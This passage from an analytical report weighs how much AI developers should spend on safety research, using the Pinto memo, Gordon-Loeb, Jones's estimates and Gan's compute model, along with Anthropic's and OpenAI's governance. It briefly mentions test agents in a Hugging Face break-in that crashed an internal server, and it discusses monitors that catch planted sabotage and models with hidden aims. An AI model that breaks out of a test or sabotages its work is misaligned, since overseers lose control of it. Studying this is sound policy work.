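|---|---|---|---|
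| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The change would have had an ROI of −64 percent. In 1977 the journalist Mark Dowie publicised the memo in a *Mother Jones* magazine exposé of the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Many people came to believe that Ford had used this calculation to decide that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car.

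The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The analysis covered cars and light trucks sold in the United States by every manufacturer, and it did not concern rear-end collisions. By then the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years. The $200,000 value of a life came from the regulator.

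Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford of blame for the Pinto. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy badly burned in a Pinto fire, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981 and found evidence that Ford had put off cheap repairs after weighing lives against profits.

The calculation depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The regulator's $200,000 consisted mostly of lost earnings, with $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. If the other figures stay the same, the change breaks even at about $690,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is roughly $1.9 million in 1973 prices. Using that value would raise the benefit to about $355 million and the ROI to nearly 160 percent.

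### Gross disproportion in British law

British safety law requires employers to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so they cannot reject one merely because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

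Suppose a $3 million measure would prevent $1 million of expected harm. Its ROI is −67 percent, so a company that considered only its return would refuse. The company may still have to pay under the British test, because a cost three times the benefit isn't necessarily grossly disproportionate. If the measure cost $100 million, the company could almost certainly refuse.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has not set a fixed ratio of cost to benefit. It cites evidence from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where inspectors suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. The cost in the Ford memo was 2.8 times the benefit, so a regulator who applied a factor of 3 could have required the change, even with each life valued at $200,000.

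When one safety budget has to pay for everything, an economist could rightly object that the $3 million could prevent $3 million of harm if spent on a better measure. But a company that refuses the measure may keep the money, and then the people at risk gain nothing. The multiplier also gives them some protection if the company underestimates the harm.

The Act covers members of the public whom an employer's work puts at risk, but Parliament passed it with workplaces such as factories and building sites in mind, and using it against an AI developer would be new. The test also needs an estimate of the expected harm, and a factor of 3 or 10 does not help much if reasonable estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

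### Rare disasters and the average

Estimates can differ that widely when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the hypothetical case below, each loss is ten times as large as the one before but still one-fifth as likely.

| Size of loss | Chance in a year | Contribution to the average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
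| $100 million | 2% | $2 million |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | $4 million |
| $10 billion | 0.08% | $8 million |
| $100 billion | 0.016% | $16 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0032% | $32 million |
| Total | | $63 million |

Half of the average annual loss comes from a disaster that happens about once in 31,000 years. A company that kept records for 20 years would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no loss above $10 million, and might reasonably conclude that its average loss was $1 million or $2 million a year. Adding a row to the table for a loss of $10 trillion would double the average.

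Suppose a safety measure costs $40 million a year and prevents all of these losses. For society the ROI is about +58 percent. But a company with $100 billion can't lose $1 trillion, so its average loss is only about $34 million and its ROI is about −15 percent.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a more extreme argument about climate change in 2009. Because disasters are so rare, he argued, the data can never show exactly how unlikely they are, and this uncertainty makes the tail heavier. He also assumed, as economists often do, that losing a dollar hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected harm then becomes infinite, and so does the amount society should be willing to pay to avoid it. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He thought it a serious warning to economists whose cost-benefit analyses left out the worst outcomes, though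 he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. If even the worst catastrophe does a finite amount of harm, the expected loss is finite too. He also pointed out that people do not behave as if they would pay any price to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. In 2015, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck added that society faces several possible catastrophes, and it may not make sense to avert all of them, even if averting each would be worthwhile by itself, because each project uses up money that the others need.

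Nordhaus was right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending on AI safety. But the company's average is still unreliable, because half of the total in the hypothetical table comes from one row, even though the table contains no infinities. The case for AI safety also doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If he is anywhere near right, the average loss is enormous even without special treatment of the tail, and it is harder to estimate how much a given research project would reduce it.

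### Anthropic's public benefit duty

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to make some safety decisions less dependent on profit by changing the decision-makers' legal duties. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, discusses their structures as a response to the problem of corporate externalities.

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' interests, other people's interests, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore approve the $40 million measure even though it would lose the company money. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three. The same protection would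 cover them if they rejected the measure.

The duty is also hard to enforce. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress at least every two years, but nobody has to audit the report, according to CNA. Only shareholders who own 2 percent of the stock or $2 million of it can sue to enforce the duty, which excludes people harmed by the company's AI unless they own that much. Delaware courts have decided very few cases on these duties, so directors and shareholders can only guess how a judge would treat a dispute about safety spending.

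Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Outside shareholders have little say over the other directors, because a special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes.

The trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must agree to that director's appointment or removal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, notes that the trustees cannot run the company or make its everyday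 decisions. If they disagree with the directors, they have to remove them, and they might not be able to remove a majority.

Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its current members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

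The structure therefore protects safety spending well against investors who want to reduce it, but much less against the founders if they start to care more about growth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains many warnings about safety but little information about safety spending. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that it also says no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The prospectus adds that the company's board might not resolve conflicts in investors' favour.

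In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, talent and safety. It gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also said in the draft that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. Those who set the budget can thus put a number on the gain from a new model but have none for the gain from safety research.

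These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will act. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so they have a reason to warn about extinction whatever they plan to do. Anthropic also states, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", a line that the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* quotes sceptically. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. If so, the prospectus may understate what Anthropic would spend on safety.

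David Hsu, a professor at Wharton, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking IPO investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

### OpenAI's terms on safety decisions

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, and OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid that. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

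- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
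- A San Francisco court will settle disputes about the agreement.

If these terms work as written, the $40 million measure is an easier decision for OpenAI's board than for Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors would weigh their company's loss against the benefit to others, while OpenAI's would have to disregard the loss. But this is true only if OpenAI's board treats the measure as a safety and security issue, a term the memorandum does not define. The memorandum also sets no minimum for spending on safety research. The committee can stop a release, but the memorandum does not let it demand a larger research budget.

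The mission is also vague. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. A board that believed faster progress would benefit humanity could cite the mission to justify spending less on safety research.

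Other critics doubt that the nonprofit has real control. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified in court that his committee twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and that nobody at the company resisted. This is some evidence that the power is real, although Kolter did not explain when or why the committee made these requests.

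Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reviewed the first year more critically. It could find no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, has any staff of its own. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supervising themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, but by September 2026 Kolter was still the only one.

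The campaign also asks whether the committee knew about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Testing resumed on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. If the committee did not know, its right of approval could not have helped, and if it did know, its duty to consider only the mission did not prevent a serious mistake.

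### Why safety budgets still need a measure of benefit

Even developers willing to spend as much as they can on safety have a use for ROI, because the same money can do very different amounts of good depending on how it is spent. Tammy Tengs and John Graham showed this for public health and safety in 1996, in a study of 185 life-saving measures in the United States. The country was spending about $21 billion a year on them and preventing about 57,000 early deaths. They calculated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,000 more.

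A developer can compare safety measures without putting a price on a disaster. Suppose one monitoring system costs $2 million and catches 60 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, while another costs $10 million and catches 80. The cheaper system costs about $33,000 for each attempt it catches. Choosing the other instead costs another $400,000 for each of the 20 extra attempts it catches. The company should probably buy the cheaper one first and ask whether a different project would do more good with the remaining $8 million. Both figures could be misleading, though, if the planted attempts aren't much like real ones.

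Measures like this favour research that produces measurable results quickly. A team that hardens a browser agent can report a lower attack rate within months, while the interpretability team may need years to learn whether its methods can detect a dangerous aim in a model. If managers rank both teams by measured results per dollar, they will underfund the interpretability team even if its work matters more. They can instead ask each team to write down what it expects to learn by a certain date and what result would lead it to stop, as the insurer does at a gate. The interpretability team might predict that its tools will find a hidden aim that colleagues have trained into a test model. If the tools fail repeatedly, the company has a reason to move the money to another safety project, whatever it believes about the value of preventing a catastrophe.

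## Working out how much to spend on safety research

A board may decide to fund safety research whether or not it earns a return, but it still has to choose an amount, such as $50 million or $5 billion. One method compares the cost of protection with the losses it prevents. Another starts from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and a third reserves a fixed share of the research budget.

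### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known formula for a protection budget. It covers how much a company should spend to protect a set of data, such as a customer list. If a breach would cost $1 billion, the chance of an attack is 50 percent, and an attack would succeed 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million.

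Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a successful attack by less than the one before, so a company should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

To find that point, the company needs to know how quickly spending works. In the simplest version of the model, spending z divides the probability of loss by (1 + az). If E is the expected loss without any spending, the company's total cost is:

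E / (1 + az) + z

This is lowest when aE / (1 + az)² = 1, which gives:

z = (√(aE) − 1) / a

The number a measures how effective the spending is, and spending 1/a would halve the probability of loss. The table applies the formula to the $100 million expected loss.

| a, per $1 million | Spending that would halve the probability | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
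| 0.04 | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| 0.16 | $6.25 million | $18.75 million | $25 million |

At 0.01, the first dollar prevents only a dollar of loss and every later dollar prevents less, so the company should spend nothing. At 0.16, protection is so effective that the company should spend less than at 0.04, and it would still be safer.

In this version, the best spending peaks at 25 percent of the expected loss, when aE is 4. Gordon and Loeb also studied a version in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, so that it shrinks as e^(−kz). The best spending is then ln(kE)/k. As a fraction of the expected loss, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent. They proved that this ceiling also holds for the first version when (1 + az) is raised to any power of one or more.

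Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) have since applied the model to AI in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, using it to ask how much a company should spend on controlling what its agents do.

### What the formula needs to know

A bank that has had hundreds of attacks might be able to estimate *a* from its records. For safety research, *a* is the effect of another million dollars on the chance of a serious accident, and a developer could hardly estimate that even from a decade of accident records.

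The expected loss is just as uncertain. If a is 0.04, the company should spend nothing when the expected loss is $10 million and $133 million when it is $1 billion.

But not knowing a matters less than the table suggests. Suppose the company spends $25 million because it guesses that a is 0.04. If a is really 0.01, the spending prevents only $20 million of loss, so the company is $5 million worse off than if it had spent nothing. If a is 0.16, the company's net gain is $55 million, about $1 million less than the best possible. A company that spends nothing forgoes a net gain of $25 million if a is 0.04 and $56 million if a is 0.16. So spending $25 million is sensible for a company that considers all three values plausible, though it could lose the whole amount if the research achieves nothing.

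### Where the 37 percent ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling holds for every form of protection with diminishing returns. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not. In some cases that meet all of their conditions, the best level of spending comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed one technical condition, it came close to 100 percent.

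His examples involve threats that enough money can remove almost completely. Suppose spending $90 million would eliminate a $100 million expected loss, with each dollar preventing nearly the same amount, about $1.11. The company should then spend the full $90 million. Some safety problems could be like this. A developer trying to prove that a model has no hidden aims, for example, might get most of the benefit only when the proof is complete.

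*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also invests rationally. The defender's best spending can then equal the entire potential loss, and small changes in how vulnerable the system is can shift it from that amount to zero. This model is relevant to research on preventing misuse because criminals also adapt to a developer's safeguards.

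*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. A developer that replaces its AI models every few months has the same reason to hesitate before paying for a safeguard that works only on the current one.

The original model also excludes catastrophes. It assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, which Gordon and Loeb considered unrealistic for very large losses. They wrote that a more risk-averse company should spend more. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor reason to refuse to fund research on the worst AI accidents.

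### Jones's estimate of what society should pay

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to put a figure on spending against the worst accident of all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value that US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. The argument then has three steps:

1. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, a person should be willing to pay 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000.
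2. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 each a year. This is 5 to 6 percent of GDP.
3. Society should reduce this figure if spending would remove only part of the risk.

For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

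The third step needs a number for effectiveness, as the Gordon-Loeb model does. The baseline assumes a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction in about a decade. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. After society has spent x years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is:

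0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

This is the version of the Gordon-Loeb model in which each dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. Jones assumed the effectiveness numbers and then varied them.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
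| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Society also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

In 10 million simulations with randomly varied assumptions, the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very low or spending had little effect. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is usually justified. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

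Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's model, summarised in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also justifies very large spending, and in some cases implies that a representative person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no special weight to people in the distant future.

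### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8 percent figure fails a cost-benefit check, because spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost more than twice what the protection is worth. It would cost each person about 1.6 years' income and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values a life at 180 years of average consumption, so that cut is worth about 0.6 years of consumption.

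The error seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending when it calculates the cost. If both calculations cover ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar produces only about 60 cents of benefit.

With this correction, the right amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP if the extinction risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent. Many experts put the risk that high. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 percent. The case for enormous spending therefore holds for people who accept such estimates. It is much weaker for those who put the risk at 1 percent, although Gilson quotes Jones as saying that even 1 percent would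 justify large and meaningful action.

The effectiveness assumption could also be far too pessimistic about small budgets. A model based on what a whole year's GDP would achieve is a poor guide to the effect of the first billion dollars, which could pay for the most promising research in a neglected field. If $1 billion cut a 1 percent extinction risk by one-hundredth, to 0.99 percent, it would save an expected 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion at $10 million each. It would still break even if it were 340 times less effective. Nobody knows whether it would break even, but a developer considering a $1 billion budget needs to know, and can't work it out from the 15.8 percent figure.

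### Objections to the value-of-life method

In *Existential AI risk*, Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares the proposal with what governments spend to prevent another possible cause of extinction, asteroid strikes. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent roughly $3 billion on planetary defence. She guesses that this halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country, which was about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, the spending would save an expected 4,000 or so American lives at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value per life she takes from Jones for the comparison. If a life were valued at $0.75 million, recommended spending would be zero even in Jones's uncorrected baseline.

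People may care about preventing extinction even if spending on it is low. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely events is adequate. Judging spending on AI safety would be even harder, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

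The model treats safety spending as separate from AI development, but Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. For example, a rule that delays an AI model deprives society of that model's benefits, in addition to the money spent on tests. He also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the sum of all individual deaths, and whether a single probability is appropriate when nobody knows the odds. Under one alternative, society would consider every probability it finds credible and choose the policy with the best result in the worst case. This would usually favour more spending, provided that the spending works.

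*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and not considering what incentives it would have to harm or help them. This objection matters less for deliberate misuse, the other danger Jones considers, because a person who uses AI to design a virus already intends harm.

### Society's optimum and one company's

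A developer could not work out how much to spend from even a perfect estimate of how much society should spend. Jones assumes a single decision-maker who pays for protection and receives all its benefits. One percent of US GDP is more than six times the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 on compute, its largest cost.

Under the Gordon-Loeb formula, the best amount to spend differs for the developer and for society. Suppose the expected loss from an accident is $1 billion, but only $100 million of it would fall on the developer, and a is 0.04. The developer does best for itself by spending $25 million, which leaves society with an expected loss of $500 million. Society does best if the developer spends $133 million, which leaves an expected loss of $158 million. The extra $108 million would reduce society's expected loss by $342 million but the developer's by only $34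 million, so a developer that counted only its own money would not spend it.

Gordon and other colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include losses to outsiders. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that the best amount to spend for society exceeds the best amount for the company by at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss. This limit depends on the same assumptions as the original ceiling.

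Rivalry between developers widens the gap. A developer's safety research mainly reduces the danger from its own models unless others adopt its methods. Jones described the developers' situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice for itself leaves them all worse off. Each keeps racing for reasons like those Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to hold back alone. Countries face the same problem, and Chevalier expects some to rely on safety research that others pay for.

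A company cannot close this gap by improving its own calculation. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and using the revenue for safety research, which would make all developers pay at the same time. Until such a tax exists, a company that wants to act in society's interest has to choose a figure some other way.

### A fixed share of the research budget

The most prominent proposal of this kind is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, which called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and their co-author Andrew Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was also a co-author.

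Bengio and colleagues argue that safety research is neglected, estimating that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Developers can often make a model more capable by training it with more compute, but the paper argues that larger models will not solve problems such as dishonest output or hidden aims, which need dedicated research. It also argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The paper describes a one-third share for safety as "comparable" to the funding for capabilities, but does not derive the figure from any estimate of risk or effectiveness.

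If OpenAI again uses half of its compute for research in 2026, a third of that research compute will be worth about $8.3 billion, more than 160 times the cost of the hypothetical $50 million safety team.

A board can set safety spending at a fixed share of the research budget without estimating the probability of harm, the value of a life or the effectiveness of safety research. A fixed share is also easy for outsiders to understand and for rivals to copy, so it suits an agreement between companies better than a formula with disputed inputs. Safety spending then grows automatically as a developer expands its research, which is roughly what it should do if more research produces more dangerous models.

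The share of a budget spent on safety research measures effort, not results. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety research that never affects a product, while a rival with a smaller share discovers a method that everyone adopts. A developer that halves the cost of running the same safety tests will report a lower share, although its models are just as safe.

Developers can also reach the target by changing what they count as safety research. The paper's list of research areas is broad, from interpretability to reducing bias, and training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capability research. OpenAI's automated monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor. If a developer counted similar monitoring as safety research, it could be more than halfway to a third without starting any new projects.

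These objections are good reasons not to treat a high share as proof of safety, but they do not help a board choose a better number. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for fixed rules. In its model, a regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows, unless the safety research also speeds up capability. The model assumes that safety compute produces useful knowledge, but in a poorly run programme it may not.

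A share is therefore most useful as a minimum that protects the safety budget when other teams want the money. The board should still ask what the research has achieved.

### Choosing projects when the results are unknown

The Gordon-Loeb model also applies to dividing the budget. The money should go where it reduces the expected loss most. Gordon and Loeb found that this is not always the most vulnerable data, because some data may be too expensive to protect. In one of their examples, the company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent.

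A safety team that followed this rule strictly would ignore problems that looked nearly hopeless. But the model covers a single period, so it leaves out the value of learning. A cheap study might show that such a problem is easier than it looked.

**Small grants.** Suppose a team has $10 million and a long list of ideas, one in ten of which would work. A full project costs $2 million, so the team can fund five. If it picks them at random, it can expect 0.5 successes.

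The team could instead run 20 pilot studies at $200,000 each, for $4 million. If pilots correctly identify whether an idea is good 80 percent of the time, about five ideas will pass, and each has a 31 percent chance of being good. The remaining $6 million is enough to finish three of them, at $1.8 million each. The team can then expect 0.9 successes, almost twice as many for slightly less money.

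Evidence from outside AI supports making small first grants. In a 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants to small companies, the economist Sabrina Howell found that first-stage grants of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, while second-stage grants of about $1 million had much less effect. However, venture capital funding reflects commercial promise, which a safety project may not have.

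If the team spends all $10 million on 50 pilots, it will have about five good ideas and no money to finish any of them. It should therefore reserve the follow-on money at the start and release it only to pilots that pass a further test. For instance, an interpretability tool that worked on a small model might get a larger grant only if it also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to resist it.

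Asteroid defence is an example of follow-on work. According to Chevalier, NASA got little money for asteroid defence for about ten years after Congress ordered it in 2005 to track dangerous asteroids. NASA then funded a single test, in which a spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. The European Space Agency launched a second probe in 2024 to examine the result. Safety teams seldom get results this clear, so they should be more willing to pay for a second group to repeat a promising experiment.

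**Limits on new money.** Researchers can use only so much new funding at once. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column from 2025, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. The estimate relies on grant databases, so it probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own staff. Even so, $310 billion would be about 3,000 times the estimate.

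At $1 million a year for each researcher, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 researchers for a year. A field of 1,000 experienced researchers that doubled every year would take more than eight years to reach that size. In Jones's baseline, the danger is only ten years away.

Money that arrives faster than people can learn the work tends to raise salaries or pay for weaker projects. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the US government's research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, so standard estimates of its effectiveness could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay can still attract people into a field, but that takes years.

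A sudden end to growth also causes trouble. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and universities expanded to match. When the growth stopped, applications kept rising, and the share that won funding fell from about 30 percent to about 20 percent. A developer that intends to spend a third of its research budget on safety may therefore do better to announce a steady increase over several years than to move the money at once.

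A team can absorb extra compute more easily than extra staff, because it can run the same experiment on a larger model or repeat it more often. But the extra runs are useful only if somebody has a good question to investigate with them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody makes it. A developer could likewise offer $20 million for a monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. It would pay nothing if nobody succeeded and would not have to guess which team was best. Prizes suit problems with a measurable answer, and they favour teams that can afford to work unpaid until they win.

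Managers can judge whether the total budget is the right size by comparing the weakest project they funded with the best one they rejected. If the rejected project looks nearly as good as most of the funded ones, the team could probably use more money. If managers had to approve projects they doubted in order to reach a spending target, the budget has grown faster than the supply of good ideas, and they should save some of it for next year.

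## Choosing whether customers or capability research gives up the compute

When a developer decides to spend more on safety research, in the short run the extra compute has to come from serving customers or from capability research.

In the first half of 2026, one percent of Anthropic's compute spending was about $90 million. Taking that much compute from paying customers would have cost Anthropic about $610 million in revenue, at its average of $6.80 per dollar of compute, and some customers would have faced tighter usage limits. Taking it from research would not have reduced sales at first, but customers would have waited slightly longer for the next model. A finance department can estimate the lost revenue from its accounts, but it has to forecast the effect of a later model.

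Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures both losses by the value of the services that customers miss. Jones estimates how much society should give up for safety, whereas Gan asks whether the compute should come from customers or capability research.

### How Gan's model works

Gan considers a single AI lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. The lab initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps this split, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example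 in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters.

The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it by about 29 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 22.1 months, but it would last about 25.5 if the lab's compute were not growing.

A year of safety research at the 5 percent share builds knowledge that cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. Half of this learning comes from studying models already in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5 to 15 percent makes total learning only about 37 percent faster.

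Some of the danger grows with each month that the lab has a model of a given capability, and some grows with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower capability research therefore keeps the lab exposed for longer at each level, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits:

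- Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.
- No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

Gan assumes that the value of the service also rises with the square root of compute, so taking the first few chips from customers reduces that value least. If their share of compute falls from 45 percent to i percent, they lose 1 − √(i/45) of the value. Setting this loss equal to 11.5 percent gives i = 45 × 0.885², or 35.2 percent. Moving the other 9.8 points to safety raises its share from 5 percent to 14.8 percent.

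### Spending early

If the lab holds the safety share at 14.8 percent throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 58 percent. With the same customer losses, a safety share of about 26 percent for the first 12 months and 5 percent afterwards lowers the chance to about 52 percent. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of the compute and drops in steps to 5 percent by about month 15, and the chance falls to 51 percent.

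Early spending works because about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability advances fastest, and everything learned before then reduces that danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips early on and its models are not yet as useful.

### When customers should pay

If the lab has already reached the 14.8 percent safety share and wants one more percentage point, taking it from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because the research then ends about three days later and safety knowledge has more time to grow. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

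How much that second delay matters depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. Customers could have up to 95 percent of the total, with safety research keeping its 5 percent. But they might still use only 45 percent if demand is limited or if chips set up for training are badly suited to serving customers.

| One more point for safety | Taken from customers | Taken from research, if customers could later use 95% | Taken from research, if customers could later use 45% |
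|---|---|---|---|
| Danger removed (customers = 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Loss of takeoff-period services | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
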